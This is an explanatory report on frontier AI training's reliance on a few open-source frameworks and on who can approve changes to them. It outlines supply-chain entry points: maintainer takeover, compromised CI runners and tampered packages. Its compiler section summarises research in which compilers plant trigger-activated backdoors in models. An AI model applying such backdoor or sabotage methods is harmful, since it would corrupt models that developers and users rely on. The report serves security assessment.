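# How frontier AI training depends on a few open-source frameworks and their maintainers

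## What a training run is built on

Training a large AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps to improve its predictions. A training run uses thousands of accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic involved, for weeks or months. Most are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The training stack is all the software a run executes, from the model's code down to the driver that operates the chip.

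Developers of the largest models write part of that stack themselves, but they build it on a few shared projects: the PyTorch and JAX frameworks, the XLA and Triton compilers, libraries such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed that spread a model over many chips, and Nvidia's CUDA libraries. Most are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, though some of Nvidia's libraries are closed source. A training run is exposed to mistakes in all this code, and anyone who can change the code can in principle alter the run.

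### One training step, from the top down

A framework is the software library a developer uses to write a model and its training loop. The two main ones are PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and JAX, which began at Google. In each turn of the loop, the program reads a batch of training data and computes the model's predictions (the forward pass). It measures how wrong they were, then works backwards through the calculation to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed a little. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

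JAX leaves much of this to small companion libraries. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) lists Grain, which loads the training data; Optax, which turns gradients into updates; and Orbax, which saves checkpoints, the copies of the weights from which a run resumes after a failure. PyTorch bundles most of these jobs into one package. In both cases, the framework layer handles data, gradients and weights directly. It also runs with the permissions of whoever started the job, so it can read any credentials that user can read, such as the keys to the cloud storage that holds the checkpoints. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs", so running a model from a stranger amounts to running that person's code.

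Executing the arithmetic one Python instruction at a time would waste much of the chip's speed, so a compiler translates the model into kernels, small programs that each run one numerical operation on the chip. The compiler often fuses neighbouring operations into a single kernel. In PyTorch, according to PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023), TorchDynamo records the model's operations as a graph, AOT Autograd adds the backward pass, and TorchInductor generates the fast code. For GPUs, TorchInductor relies on Triton, a kernel language and compiler that Philippe Tillet began as a doctoral student at Harvard and OpenAI then developed. JAX uses the XLA compiler, which also accepts PyTorch models. XLA passes part of its output to Triton, according to OpenXLA's *XLA Terminology*, so a company that switched from PyTorch to JAX might still depend on Triton.

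A compiler produces the instructions that process all of the training data. *ImpNet* (2022) demonstrated that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger in the input, without leaving any sign in the weights. The trigger worked every time, and clean inputs gave normal results. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) demonstrated a similar attack using uncompromised compilers. The attacker prepares a model that behaves well until the tiny numerical differences that compilation usually introduces switch the backdoor on. This worked on six models and three compilers. Both experiments used already trained models that were being prepared for use, so they are evidence of how much a compiler can change unnoticed, but only indirect evidence about training.

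The next layer exists because a large model does not fit on one chip. For Llama-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives this breakdown of the memory that training needs:

| What the chips must hold | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Weights | 810 GB |
| Gradients | 1,620 GB |
| The optimizer's records on each weight | 4,860 GB |
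| Activations (intermediate results that the backward pass needs) | 5,575 GB |
| Total | 12,865 GB |

That would fill more than sixty of Google's Ironwood TPUs, which have 192 GiB of memory each (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025, *From silicon to softmax*). Megatron Core, the main library in Nvidia's Megatron-LM, runs on top of PyTorch and can divide the work among chips in five ways. Tensor parallelism splits single weight matrices, and pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. Data parallelism gives each copy of the model different data, and context parallelism divides long inputs. Expert parallelism puts the separate sub-networks ("experts") of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips; such a model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many experts. Microsoft's DeepSpeed does a similar job, mainly by dividing the weights, gradients and optimizer records among the chips.

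Libraries of this kind control which chips average their gradients together. Megatron Core marks the experts' weights so that their gradients go to a different group of chips than the other weights' gradients do. A mistake there could let the run continue while copies of the same expert receive different updates and drift apart.

The averaging is a form of collective communication, in which many chips combine or exchange numbers through operations such as all-reduce. NCCL is the usual library for this on Nvidia hardware. In one common arrangement, each layer's backward pass triggers one operation that sums gradients across chips and another that distributes the updated weights. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) counts 202 collective calls per GPU in one training step of Llama 8B, a small model by current standards. Software in this position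 can read or alter every gradient and weight it carries. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the library critical and adds that outsiders do not understand its inner workings well.

For speed, PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. Anyone who can reach the network can run code with the training job's permissions. The PyTorch project documents this and intends the features for closed internal networks, so the cluster's owner has to provide the protection.

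The vendor's libraries of ready-made, heavily tuned kernels sit below the compiler and the framework. On Nvidia's chips, cuBLAS multiplies matrices, and cuDNN handles convolutions and attention. JAX calls these libraries only through XLA, according to Nvidia's guide to the JAX stack. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplications took about 70% of the running time for Llama-3 405B, so a fault in one such kernel would affect a large part of the computation. The driver is the lowest layer and is part of the operating system's kernel (an unrelated use of the word). Programs can reach the GPU only through the driver, according to the blog post *compute infrastructure for ml workloads*. Code at that level can read the memory of every program on the machine.

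Except for the driver, these layers generally load into the same process, and the operating system does not isolate libraries within a process from one another. A sabotaged maths library could therefore read a cloud key as easily as a sabotaged framework could. The layers differ in which changes would look natural. Code that opens a network connection is normal in NCCL and very odd in cuBLAS, whereas a slightly different rounding rule would attract little notice in either.

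### From a proposed change to an installed package

PyTorch is a good example because it documents its procedure in more detail than most projects do. Its code is kept on the hosting service GitHub in a repository, which stores files along with their full history. This public project is the upstream for a company that builds on PyTorch. A company that keeps its own copy and changes it independently has a fork.

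Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which shows the exact lines to add or remove. Continuous integration (CI) servers then automatically build the code with the change and run the tests. Many of PyTorch's tests need GPUs, and some run on self-hosted runners, which are CI machines that the project operates itself instead of renting GitHub's. Someone must approve a newcomer's pull request before it can use these machines. To reduce the number of these approvals, the project readily gives regular contributors write access to the repository.

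The merge right is the technical permission to have a change accepted into the main code, and it is separate from write access. It depends on the maintainers, who have recognised authority to approve changes to all or part of the project. A file in the repository lists who may approve what. According to an older Linux Foundation guide, contributors need approval from the maintainers of every module they have touched. PyTorch also has a small group of core maintainers who can overrule the maintainers of single modules. Once the change is approved, the contributor leaves a comment addressed to a merge bot. The bot checks the approvals against the file and, according to PyTorch's *Bot commands*, waits by default for the required tests to pass before it merges the change. Only the bot and the repository's administrators can write to the main branch, the line of code from which releases come.

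Merged code reaches users in batches. For version 2.14, PyTorch stopped taking new changes on 7 August 2026 and scheduled the release branch for the week of 10 August (PyTorch, 2026). A release engineer cuts this branch, a separate line of code that takes only small fixes, each copied over individually ("cherry-picked"). Pushing a tag, a label on one exact state of the code, starts the official builds, as PyTorch's release instructions describe. These builds produce a release candidate, which anyone can install from a test channel. Version 2.14 came out on 2 September. The project had shortened the interval between branch and release to about three weeks (PyTorch, 2026), so outside testers had roughly that long to try the candidates.

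Users install a wheel, a prebuilt Python package that needs no compiling. The project first copies the wheels to its own download server and then to PyPI, the public index from which Python's installer fetches packages by default. The two do not always hold the same wheels. For example, PyTorch published the 2.14 wheels for Python 3.15 only on its own server (PyTorch, 2026). Users can trace a wheel to its source code and build system through a provenance attestation, a signed statement that identifies both.

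### Where an attacker can get in

The path has four points of entry: the people who approve changes, the change itself, the build servers and the published package.

An attacker can gain the right to merge code or publish releases by stealing a maintainer's account, or by doing useful work for long enough to become a maintainer. Both are forms of maintainer takeover. An attacker without those rights can still hide a flaw in an ordinary pull request and succeed if reviewers miss it.

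Build servers are exposed because a public project runs strangers' code on them. In Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, the maintainers of one Apache project describe the danger as offering "remote code execution as a service". Some of PyTorch's test machines serve unrelated pull requests one after another, so a malicious pull request could leave behind a program that is still running when the next one arrives. PyTorch's policy, shipped with version 2.6 in early 2025, calls for keeping secrets off those machines, building releases from scratch on fresh ones, and storing the upload credentials elsewhere, which adds a manual step. Attackers look for weaknesses in these systems. In November 2026, someone used thousands of hijacked accounts to run a program that steals CI secrets in at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked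 GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026).

When attackers tamper with a package but not its public source code, reviewing the source does not reveal the change. *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two malicious releases that ran when Python started and collected cloud and CI credentials. One compromise can also lead to another. In *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, Arghire (2026) reported that hackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to push and to approve malicious packages. Neither Agent Framework nor LiteLLM is a core part of a training stack, but many users also install PyTorch from PyPI.

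How much each point matters depends on how a company gets the code. A company that builds PyTorch from source in its own fork never installs the public wheel, so it can ignore many of the problems that might affect that wheel. But it still copies upstream changes, including any that upstream's reviewers should have rejected.

### What "concentration" can mean

People who call this software concentrated may mean any of three things. One is monoculture, where many developers run the same project and so share its flaws. Another is that few people have permission to merge changes, so an attacker has only a few accounts to steal and the project is short of reviewers when somebody quits. The third is employer concentration, where there may be many maintainers but they work for the same company, so one management decision can redirect or remove them all.

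A project can have many contributors overall but very few in the module that a training run needs. PyTorch 2.14 contains 2,995 commits (single recorded changes) from 487 contributors. Yet the first seven items that PyTorch lists under distributed training, the part that matters most to a large run, credit only engineers at Meta, and one engineer appears in six of them. The items on faster computation for Apple's chips credit people at Hugging Face, Thinking Machines Lab and Apple. These credits are a weak guide to who can merge changes, since the person who writes a change should not be the person who approves it.

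Someone judging how exposed a particular run is therefore starts by listing which of these projects the developer uses and whether it installs public packages or maintains a fork. The next step is to find out how many people can approve a change, who employs them and who can overrule them, first in PyTorch, then in the projects that a single company runs, then in Nvidia's libraries. After that, the assessor can ask how hard it would be for an attacker to become a maintainer, whether reviewers would catch sabotage in numerical code, and how well the test servers and published packages would withstand an attack. The answers bear on whether sharing one framework makes everybody's training safer or more fragile, which is still disputed.

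## Finding out which software frontier developers use

Companies that train the largest models rarely publish a full list of the software used in a training run. Outsiders have to piece one together from model documentation, technical papers, released code and job advertisements, most of them written for other purposes. These sources are usually enough to identify the framework, but they contain much less about the software beneath it and hardly ever include version numbers.

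### Ranking the evidence

The best starting point is a developer's own documentation of a specific model, such as a transparency page or a model card (a short public document on how a company built and tested a model). The company knows what software it used, and it is describing a named model with a release date. But these documents often cover software in only one sentence.

Technical reports often explain how engineers divided the work among chips. But a report describes one model at one time, and companies tend to write the detailed ones for models whose weights they release, which may not be their strongest. Released training code could show more, including software versions, if the developer confirmed that it had used exactly this code for the model in question. Companies usually release only a tidied-up library, a single component, or code for running the finished model. When xAI released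 Grok-1 in 2024, for example, it included JAX code for loading and running the model but no training code.

Engineers' talks, interviews and posts rank lower, because the speaker may be describing one team's work or an experiment that the company later dropped. Job advertisements come last. They are often more recent than any report and show what a team expects a new employee to work on, but recruiters list skills that would be useful as well as tools that the company runs, and other sites leave copies up after the job has gone. Suppliers' announcements need similar care. A chip maker wants to sell more chips, and although it knows who bought them, it has less reason to know what software the buyer's engineers installed.

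Some dependencies can be inferred from others. A developer that says it uses JAX also depends on XLA, and a run on Nvidia's GPUs needs Nvidia's driver. Such a run probably also uses NCCL, but this inference is weaker because a large developer has the staff to replace NCCL.

### Anthropic's transparency page

Anthropic (2026) summarises its recent models in a public Transparency Hub. In the version dated 2 October 2026, the entry for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists the software and hardware used in development as cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, "supported by development frameworks including PyTorch, JAX, and Triton". The entry for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, names the same three frameworks but only Amazon's and Google's clouds, so Anthropic evidently edits the text between models. Anthropic had already named all three frameworks in its Claude 3 model card in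 March 2024.

The word "including" in Anthropic's statement means that there may be other projects, and "development" could cover preparing data and testing the model as well as training it. Anthropic does not match any of the three projects to a type of chip. The names of the clouds don't identify the chips either, since Amazon and Google each rent out Nvidia's GPUs alongside chips of their own design. The statement implies that Anthropic depends on all three projects somewhere in its work, and on XLA through JAX. How much of a given run uses PyTorch and how much uses JAX is unknown.

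The row on the software and hardware used in development is missing for the stronger models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, came out in June 2026. Their entries still give a knowledge cutoff and link to guidance for developers, but they omit this row. Anthropic also left it out for all five models it released in September and October: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

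The two omissions probably have different causes. The autumn entries also lack the rows on where customers can use the model, how to integrate it and its knowledge cutoff, so Anthropic seems to have moved to a shorter format. A shorter format does not explain the June omission, because Sonnet 5 got the row that month and Fable 5 did not, and Opus 5 got it in July. The page gives no reason, but Anthropic may have wanted to disclose less about its most capable model, or someone may have forgotten the row.

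Anthropic named the same three projects in June and in July, so it is very unlikely to have trained Fable 5 on an entirely different stack in between. An assessor can reasonably assume that Fable 5 used them too, as long as the assessor labels this as an inference. The inference gets weaker with every release for which Anthropic doesn't name the projects.

### Google's chain of model cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains Google's clearest statement: "Training was done using JAX and ML Pathways". The training ran on Google's own TPUs, and Pathways is Google's system for coordinating one computation across many chips. Unlike Anthropic, Google explicitly says that it used the software for training.

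Later cards are harder to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) has a heading for software, but the text under it only refers to the card for the previous model, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026). That card refers to *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026), which refers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025). The December card has the same sentence about JAX and ML Pathways as the Gemini 3 Pro card. A reader who follows these references to learn what Google used for the August model therefore finds only a statement about a different model, eight months older.

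Google justifies the references by saying that each model is based on the one before. That is a fair reason for the architecture, but software changes faster. If Google had rewritten half of its training code between December and August, the references would still lead to the same sentence about software.

Two other cards from 2026 make it unlikely that Google has changed frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* repeats the sentence. Google DeepMind (2026) also names JAX in its card of 30 July for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is fairly direct evidence from the middle of the chain. The cards are good evidence that Google still trains with JAX, but the identical wording in several of them suggests that Google copies the sentence from one to the next, so they are poor evidence that anyone checked the details for each model.

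The evidence so far covers the Gemini 3 series and its offshoots. Google DeepMind's dated index, *Model cards*, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. That card is a better starting point for assessing Gemini 4 than assuming the answer for Gemini 3 still applies. Dated copies of the cards are worth keeping because Google warns that it may update them and has already moved them from one website to another.

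### OpenAI: frameworks and networking

OpenAI has described its network in far more detail than its framework, and the two are easy to run together.

The best model documentation on frameworks is OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models released in August 2025. OpenAI trained them on Nvidia H100 GPUs with PyTorch and "expert-optimized" Triton kernels. The models also use Flash Attention, a method that reduces the memory needed for one of a language model's main operations. The card is more informative than Anthropic's row because it gives the framework, kernel language and chip for the same run.

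That run was small by frontier standards. The larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which 100,000 GPUs could supply in less than a day. OpenAI's flagship models need much more, and the company may train them with different software from what it uses for modest runs. OpenAI announced in January 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, so PyTorch is the natural guess for the flagships too, but the announcement is too old to confirm what the company uses now.

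Job advertisements supply some of the missing information. OpenAI's *Research Infrastructure Engineer*, a post in its training-systems group, involves debugging problems that span "Python, PyTorch, distributed systems, GPUs, networking, and storage". OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Platform Systems* describes a team that builds the infrastructure for training the company's flagship models, including work on collective communication, splitting models across chips, and detecting failures. OpenAI's *Training* (2026), a February advertisement for a machine-learning framework engineer, describes a system that runs everything from early experiments to frontier-scale training. A copy of an advertisement for the same role on Interesting Engineering's jobs site mentions "our internal training framework".

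The most natural reading of the advertisements together is that OpenAI has written much of the middle of its stack and kept PyTorch underneath. According to the February advertisement, its frameworks contain the training loop, the handling of the run's state, and checkpoints that survive failures. A company can write its own code for all of these on top of PyTorch, so the phrase "internal training framework" does not imply that OpenAI has replaced PyTorch.

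Some job advertisements are too vague to show which software a developer uses for training. One from OpenAI for a GPT infrastructure engineer lists experience with "technologies such as CUDA, ROCm, Triton, LLVM, or MLIR" as a requirement. A candidate could meet it by knowing only one of these, so the list doesn't establish that OpenAI uses ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Much of the role also seems to concern running finished models. The advertisement includes Triton Inference Server too, an Nvidia product for serving models that is unrelated to the Triton compiler, so a keyword search for "Triton" would count both.

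OpenAI has said much more about its network. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (May 2026) describes Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. MRC runs in the network interfaces that connect GPUs. It spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using a path when data goes missing, so a broken link no longer stops the run. OpenAI uses MRC on all its largest supercomputers with Nvidia's GB200 systems and has trained several models with it. While training a recent model for ChatGPT and Codex, its engineers restarted four major switches without coordinating with the team running the job.

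OpenAI's post about MRC is first-hand evidence about frontier runs, unlike the gpt-oss card. But MRC only carries data between chips. The post covers switches in detail but names no framework, so it doesn't show whose Python code runs on the GPUs.

Nvidia, a supplier to OpenAI, said in a blog post updated in February 2026 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 on Nvidia's Hopper and GB200 systems and GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200. Training both models therefore required Nvidia's driver. The post also mentions Nvidia's "full-stack" infrastructure but does not say which of the company's libraries OpenAI used.

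### Developers that release weights

Companies that give away model weights have generally written more about training, though some of their best statements are now old.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on up to 16,000 H100 GPUs. Meta's engineers used a recorder built into PyTorch to diagnose stalled communication, and they ran their own version of NCCL. When xAI announced its first Grok model in November 2023, it said it had built a custom training stack on Kubernetes (a system for managing programs across many machines), the programming language Rust, and JAX. Neither account shows what Meta or xAI trains with at the end of 2026.

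A developer that trains its models with in-house software may still depend on shared open-source projects. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek wrote that it had trained the model with HAI-LLM, a framework that its engineers had made "from the ground up". In an April 2025 note about its plans to release code, the company acknowledged that its training framework relies on PyTorch. Both statements can be true, because engineers use "framework" for whatever layer they are writing. For the same reason, OpenAI's use of an internal framework does not show that it is independent of the shared projects.

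For Moonshot and Alibaba, the evidence concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model produces answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Moonshot's January 2025 report on Kimi k1.5 describes using Megatron for training and vLLM, an open-source program, to generate the answers. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, mentions Megatron in passing as an example of a training engine while explaining the team's own practice. This is weaker evidence than a statement that Alibaba used Megatron for a particular model. Nvidia's model card for Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, is more direct evidence because it names Megatron-LM as the software for pretraining, the first and longest stage. Megatron runs on PyTorch, so evidence that a developer uses Megatron is also evidence that it uses PyTorch.

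### What each developer has disclosed

The table gives the date of each statement. "Implied" marks a dependency that follows from another cell, and a dash marks a layer for which the sources above name no software.

| Developer | Framework | Compiler or kernels | Distribution and communication | Chips and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PyTorch and JAX, for Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) | Triton, for Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026); XLA implied | – | Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds (Anthropic, July 2026) |
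| Google | JAX, for Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, November 2025) and Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind, July 2026) | XLA implied | ML Pathways, for Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, November 2025) | TPUs (Google DeepMind, November 2025) |
| OpenAI | PyTorch, for gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025); PyTorch in a training job (OpenAI, undated) | Triton, for gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | In-house training software (OpenAI, February 2026) | Nvidia GB200 and MRC (OpenAI, May 2026) |
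| Meta | PyTorch, for Llama 3 (Meta, July 2024) | – | Own version of NCCL (Meta, July 2024) | Nvidia H100 (Meta, July 2024) |
| xAI | JAX, for the first Grok (xAI, November 2023) | XLA implied | In-house, with Rust and Kubernetes (xAI, November 2023) | – |
| DeepSeek | PyTorch (DeepSeek, April 2025) | – | HAI-LLM, in-house (DeepSeek, December 2024) | Nvidia H800 (DeepSeek, December 2024) |
| Moonshot | PyTorch implied | – | Megatron, for reinforcement learning (Moonshot, January 2025) | – |
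| Alibaba | PyTorch implied | – | Megatron, as an example (Qwen team, July 2025) | – |
| Nvidia | PyTorch implied | – | Megatron-LM, for Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia, December 2025) | Nvidia GPUs implied |

Every developer in the table uses PyTorch or JAX, and Anthropic uses both. Public evidence on this subject is rarely firmer than this. Developers most often describe their own software in the distribution and communication column, so the number of PyTorch users is a poor guide to how many of them share the code that moves gradients between chips.

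### What outsiders cannot see

If somebody discovers a serious flaw in one release of PyTorch, the table shows which companies should be worried, but not which of them ran that release, because none of its entries gives a version. Release dates can rule out some versions. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, so it cannot have trained that model on the finished version of PyTorch 2.14, which came out in September. Nothing in the public record shows the oldest version it could have used. A team may freeze its software for months to keep a long run stable, or build from the newest upstream code every week.

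Private forks make the problem worse. A company that installs the public package and one that has spent three years altering its own copy would both write "PyTorch" on a model card. Outsiders learn of a fork mainly when its owner mentions it, as Meta did with NCCL. In a note of April 2025, DeepSeek said it ran its models on a heavily customised copy of vLLM that was more than a year old, and gave this as one reason for not releasing the whole program. Forks of training software could diverge from the public version in the same way. When maintainers of the public version announce a flaw, outsiders cannot tell whether such a fork contains the faulty code.

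The share of code that a developer has rewritten is equally hard to determine. OpenAI's job advertisements are compatible with a fairly thin layer of its own code over PyTorch and NCCL, but also with a stack in which it has replaced nearly everything except the part of PyTorch that computes gradients. OpenAI would depend on open-source code much more in the first case, but both cases would produce the same entry in the table. Even an exact percentage would be a poor measure of that dependence, because a few hundred lines in a widely used kernel can matter more than a hundred thousand lines of monitoring code.

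Disclosures also often don't make clear which stage of a run used the software they name. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, data preparation and testing can each use different software, and a flaw in the program that filters training data is a different problem from a flaw in the optimizer. The Moonshot and Alibaba entries are unusual because they make the stage clear.

### What a software bill of materials would add

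A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out the minimum such a list should contain: each component's supplier, name, version and identifiers, which other components it depends on, who compiled the list, and when. For a training run, the list would naturally cover the container image, the packaged software that each machine loads before it starts work.

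Such a list would show which versions a developer had used. On the day a project announced a flaw, the developer could search its lists for every run that used the affected release, including runs that had finished months earlier and produced models still in use. If the list included a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes when the file does), an auditor could also compare the developer's copy of a library with the public wheel. A mismatch would show that the developer had built or altered its own copy.

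A list of the software a developer uses would not reveal what the developer had changed, or who had approved the change. It would also omit anything that the tool used to make it couldn't detect. For example, a tool that reads Python's package records would miss a kernel that an engineer had pasted into the company's own repository. A published list would also help attackers, who could look up which old components a company still runs. A developer could avoid that by giving the list to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

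European law comes closest to requiring a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a piece of software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, obliges manufacturers of digital products to draw up a bill covering at least the top-level dependencies, with the main duties applying from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers do not have to publish it. The duty applies to products that a company puts on the EU market, and a training stack that never leaves the developer's own data centres is not obviously such a product. In the United States, a 2021 executive order led to guidance on bills of materials, but it has a similar limitation because it covers software that the federal government buys.

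Laws written for AI have looser requirements. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the design of the training process and the tools needed to integrate the model into other systems, but not to list components. The documentation form in the EU's 2025 code of practice for these models has an entry for the software required to use a model, which can differ from the software used to train it. According to Google's Gemini 3 Pro card, for example, customers need no particular software, but Google used JAX and ML Pathways to train the model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a new model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, but not the software they trained it with. An entry like the one for Opus 5 is therefore largely voluntary, and Anthropic could omit it for Fable 5 without breaking these rules.

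## Counting who can approve changes, and who employs them

Every developer in the table above uses PyTorch or JAX, so the people who can approve changes to those two projects have some influence over nearly all large training runs. Measuring how concentrated that influence is takes four steps:

1. List everyone with merge rights, using the file or settings that the merging software actually reads.
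2. Go through the past year's merged changes and count who approved them.
3. Find out who employed each of those people on a stated date.
4. Compute the measures below, for the whole project and again for each part that a training run needs.

The lists from steps 1 and 2 usually differ because some people keep a merge right for years without using it. Someone worried about attackers should count everyone who holds the right, since a dormant account is still worth stealing, but someone worried about a shortage of reviewers should count only those who use it.

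### The bus factor and the Herfindahl index

The bus factor is the smallest number of people whose loss (if they were hit by a bus, say) would stall a project. It depends on what counts as stalling. If three people can approve changes to a module, and stalling means that no one is left to approve them, the bus factor is three, but work would slow down well before the last person left. A more cautious measure is the smallest number of people who together gave half of the past year's approvals.

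The Herfindahl index measures employer concentration. Economists use it for market shares. To apply it to a project, work out each employer's share of the maintainers, square the shares and add them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if everyone works for the same company and 1/n if n employers have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized employers, so 0.5 is as concentrated as an even split between two companies.

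A project can look safe on one measure and risky on the other. A company's own project with 200 reviewers, all of them employees, has a high bus factor but an index of 1. A project run by two friends at different universities has an index of 0.5, but would lose half its capacity if one of them resigned.

### PyTorch's core maintainers

When Alban Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki joined PyTorch's core maintainers, PyTorch gave the employer of all seven members. Five worked at Meta: Desmaison, Gregory Chanan, Edward Yang, Nikita Shulga and Soumith Chintala, who co-founded PyTorch. Bialecki worked at Nvidia, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. The index was therefore

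H = (5/7)² + (1/7)² + (1/7)² = 27/49 ≈ 0.55

which is equivalent to about 1.8 equal-sized employers. The same announcement says that members keep their places when they change jobs. Meta could have told its five to spend their working hours on something else, but it could not have removed them from the group.

The same seven people were still the core maintainers in August 2025, according to PyTorch's *Core Maintainer Meeting Aug 15th, 2025* (2025). That November, Chintala announced in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025) that he was leaving Meta after eleven years. He is now chief technology officer of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, according to his AI Engineer speaker profile, *Soumith Chintala*. If nobody else had changed employers in the meantime, his move alone cut the index from 0.55 to 19/49, or 0.39. The move changed nobody's permissions, and he remained lead core maintainer,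 the person who decides when the others cannot agree, until the group unanimously chose Desmaison to replace him in May 2026, according to PyTorch's *Core Maintainer Meeting April 17th* (2026).

In January 2026, Desmaison welcomed Natalia Gimelshein, Horace He and Joe Spisak as core maintainers in *New Core Maintainers Announcement*, after the group had looked for gaps in the roles its members covered. By the spring, Dzhulgakov was emeritus, PyTorch's term for a maintainer who has stepped back. That left nine core maintainers, and PyTorch listed the same nine for its meeting in August 2026.

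The August list doesn't name employers. Bialecki was at Nvidia when he joined, and Chintala is at Thinking Machines Lab. Chintala's farewell post names Chanan, Desmaison, Yang and Spisak among the people running PyTorch after him, which suggests that Meta employed all four. That leaves Shulga, whose last stated employer was Meta, and Gimelshein and Horace He, for whom the January announcement gives none. The index depends heavily on where these three work:

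| Where Shulga, Gimelshein and Horace He work | Core maintainers per employer | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All at Meta | Meta 7, Nvidia 1, Thinking Machines 1 | 51/81 = 0.63 |
| Shulga and Gimelshein at Meta, Horace He at Thinking Machines | Meta 6, Thinking Machines 2, Nvidia 1 | 41/81 = 0.51 |
| Shulga at Meta, the others at Thinking Machines | Meta 5, Thinking Machines 3, Nvidia 1 | 35/81 = 0.43 |
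| All at Thinking Machines | Meta 4, Thinking Machines 4, Nvidia 1 | 33/81 = 0.41 |
| Each at a different company not yet in the group | Meta 4, five others with 1 each | 21/81 = 0.26 |

Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab's research blog in September 2025. If he still works there, the index is at most 0.51, so the group is probably a little less concentrated than when it had seven members. Meta still has the most members in every row except the fourth, where it ties with Thinking Machines.

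The list of nine may also overstate how many people take part in a given decision. Before the May meeting, the group voted 5–1 to change the status of ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for phones and other small devices, so at least three members did not vote for or against. But the list leaves out some people with influence. In his post, Chintala also places three colleagues he calls Suo, John and Jana "at the table", and none of them is a core maintainer. Managers who decide what Meta's engineers work on can shape PyTorch without having the right to merge changes.

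### The file that sets the permissions

PyTorch's merge bot checks a file called merge_rules. Each rule in the file has a name and lists the file paths it covers, the people who may approve changes to those paths, and the automatic checks that must pass. When PyTorch's *[GHF][BE] Move merge rules to yaml* changed the file's format in 2022, the rule for core maintainers listed four people and used the pattern "*", which matches every file in the repository. Another change that year, PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized*, made merge_rules the authoritative list of maintainers because the file "actually defines permissions".

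PyTorch's *Add GitHub merge rules* started the file with rules for three areas: an exporter that converts models to another format, code for fusing GPU kernels, and the CI scripts. Each area had one or two named reviewers. Soon afterwards PyTorch added a group, "pytorch/metamates", to help coordinate merges between GitHub and Meta's internal review system. Because the file can list groups, a single line can give merge rights to any number of people without naming them.

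Later changes show who was in the group. PyTorch's *[GH1] Add linalg related changes to merge rules* let linear-algebra experts from Quansight, a software consultancy, approve changes "in addition to metamates". It contrasted this with the "superuser rule", which allowed only metamates to approve. In 2023, PyTorch's *Add merge_rule for "functorch" module* let contributors from outside Meta approve changes to another library without waiting for someone at Meta. The project probably wouldn't have needed these exceptions if outsiders already had broad approval rights.

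If the superuser rule still exists and covers the whole repository, as its name suggests, every metamate can approve changes. There would then possibly be far more than nine approvers, nearly all of them working for Meta. The bus factor would be high and the Herfindahl index close to 1, so the index for the nine core maintainers would greatly understate Meta's share of the merge rights. GitHub shows a group's members only to people inside the organisation, so an outside assessor would have to ask the project how large the group is.

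The file also grants a role that the public maintainers page leaves out. In early 2023, Yang's commit *Add Skylion007 as a core reviewer* gave review permission to a contributor who had been cleaning up the project's C++ code. The commit lists Chintala and Skylion007 himself as approvers, so counting names would overstate how many independent people checked it.

The maintainers page and merge_rules can become inconsistent because people update them by hand. PyTorch's *[docs] Person of interest update* reported in 2022 that discrepancies remained. For example, merge_rules split the work on Intel processors into many categories that the page did not have. When Kiuk Chung and Tristan Rice became maintainers of distributed training in 2023, PyTorch's *[PT-D] Update CODEOWNERS, merge_rules, and Persons-of-Interest* had to make three files consistent.

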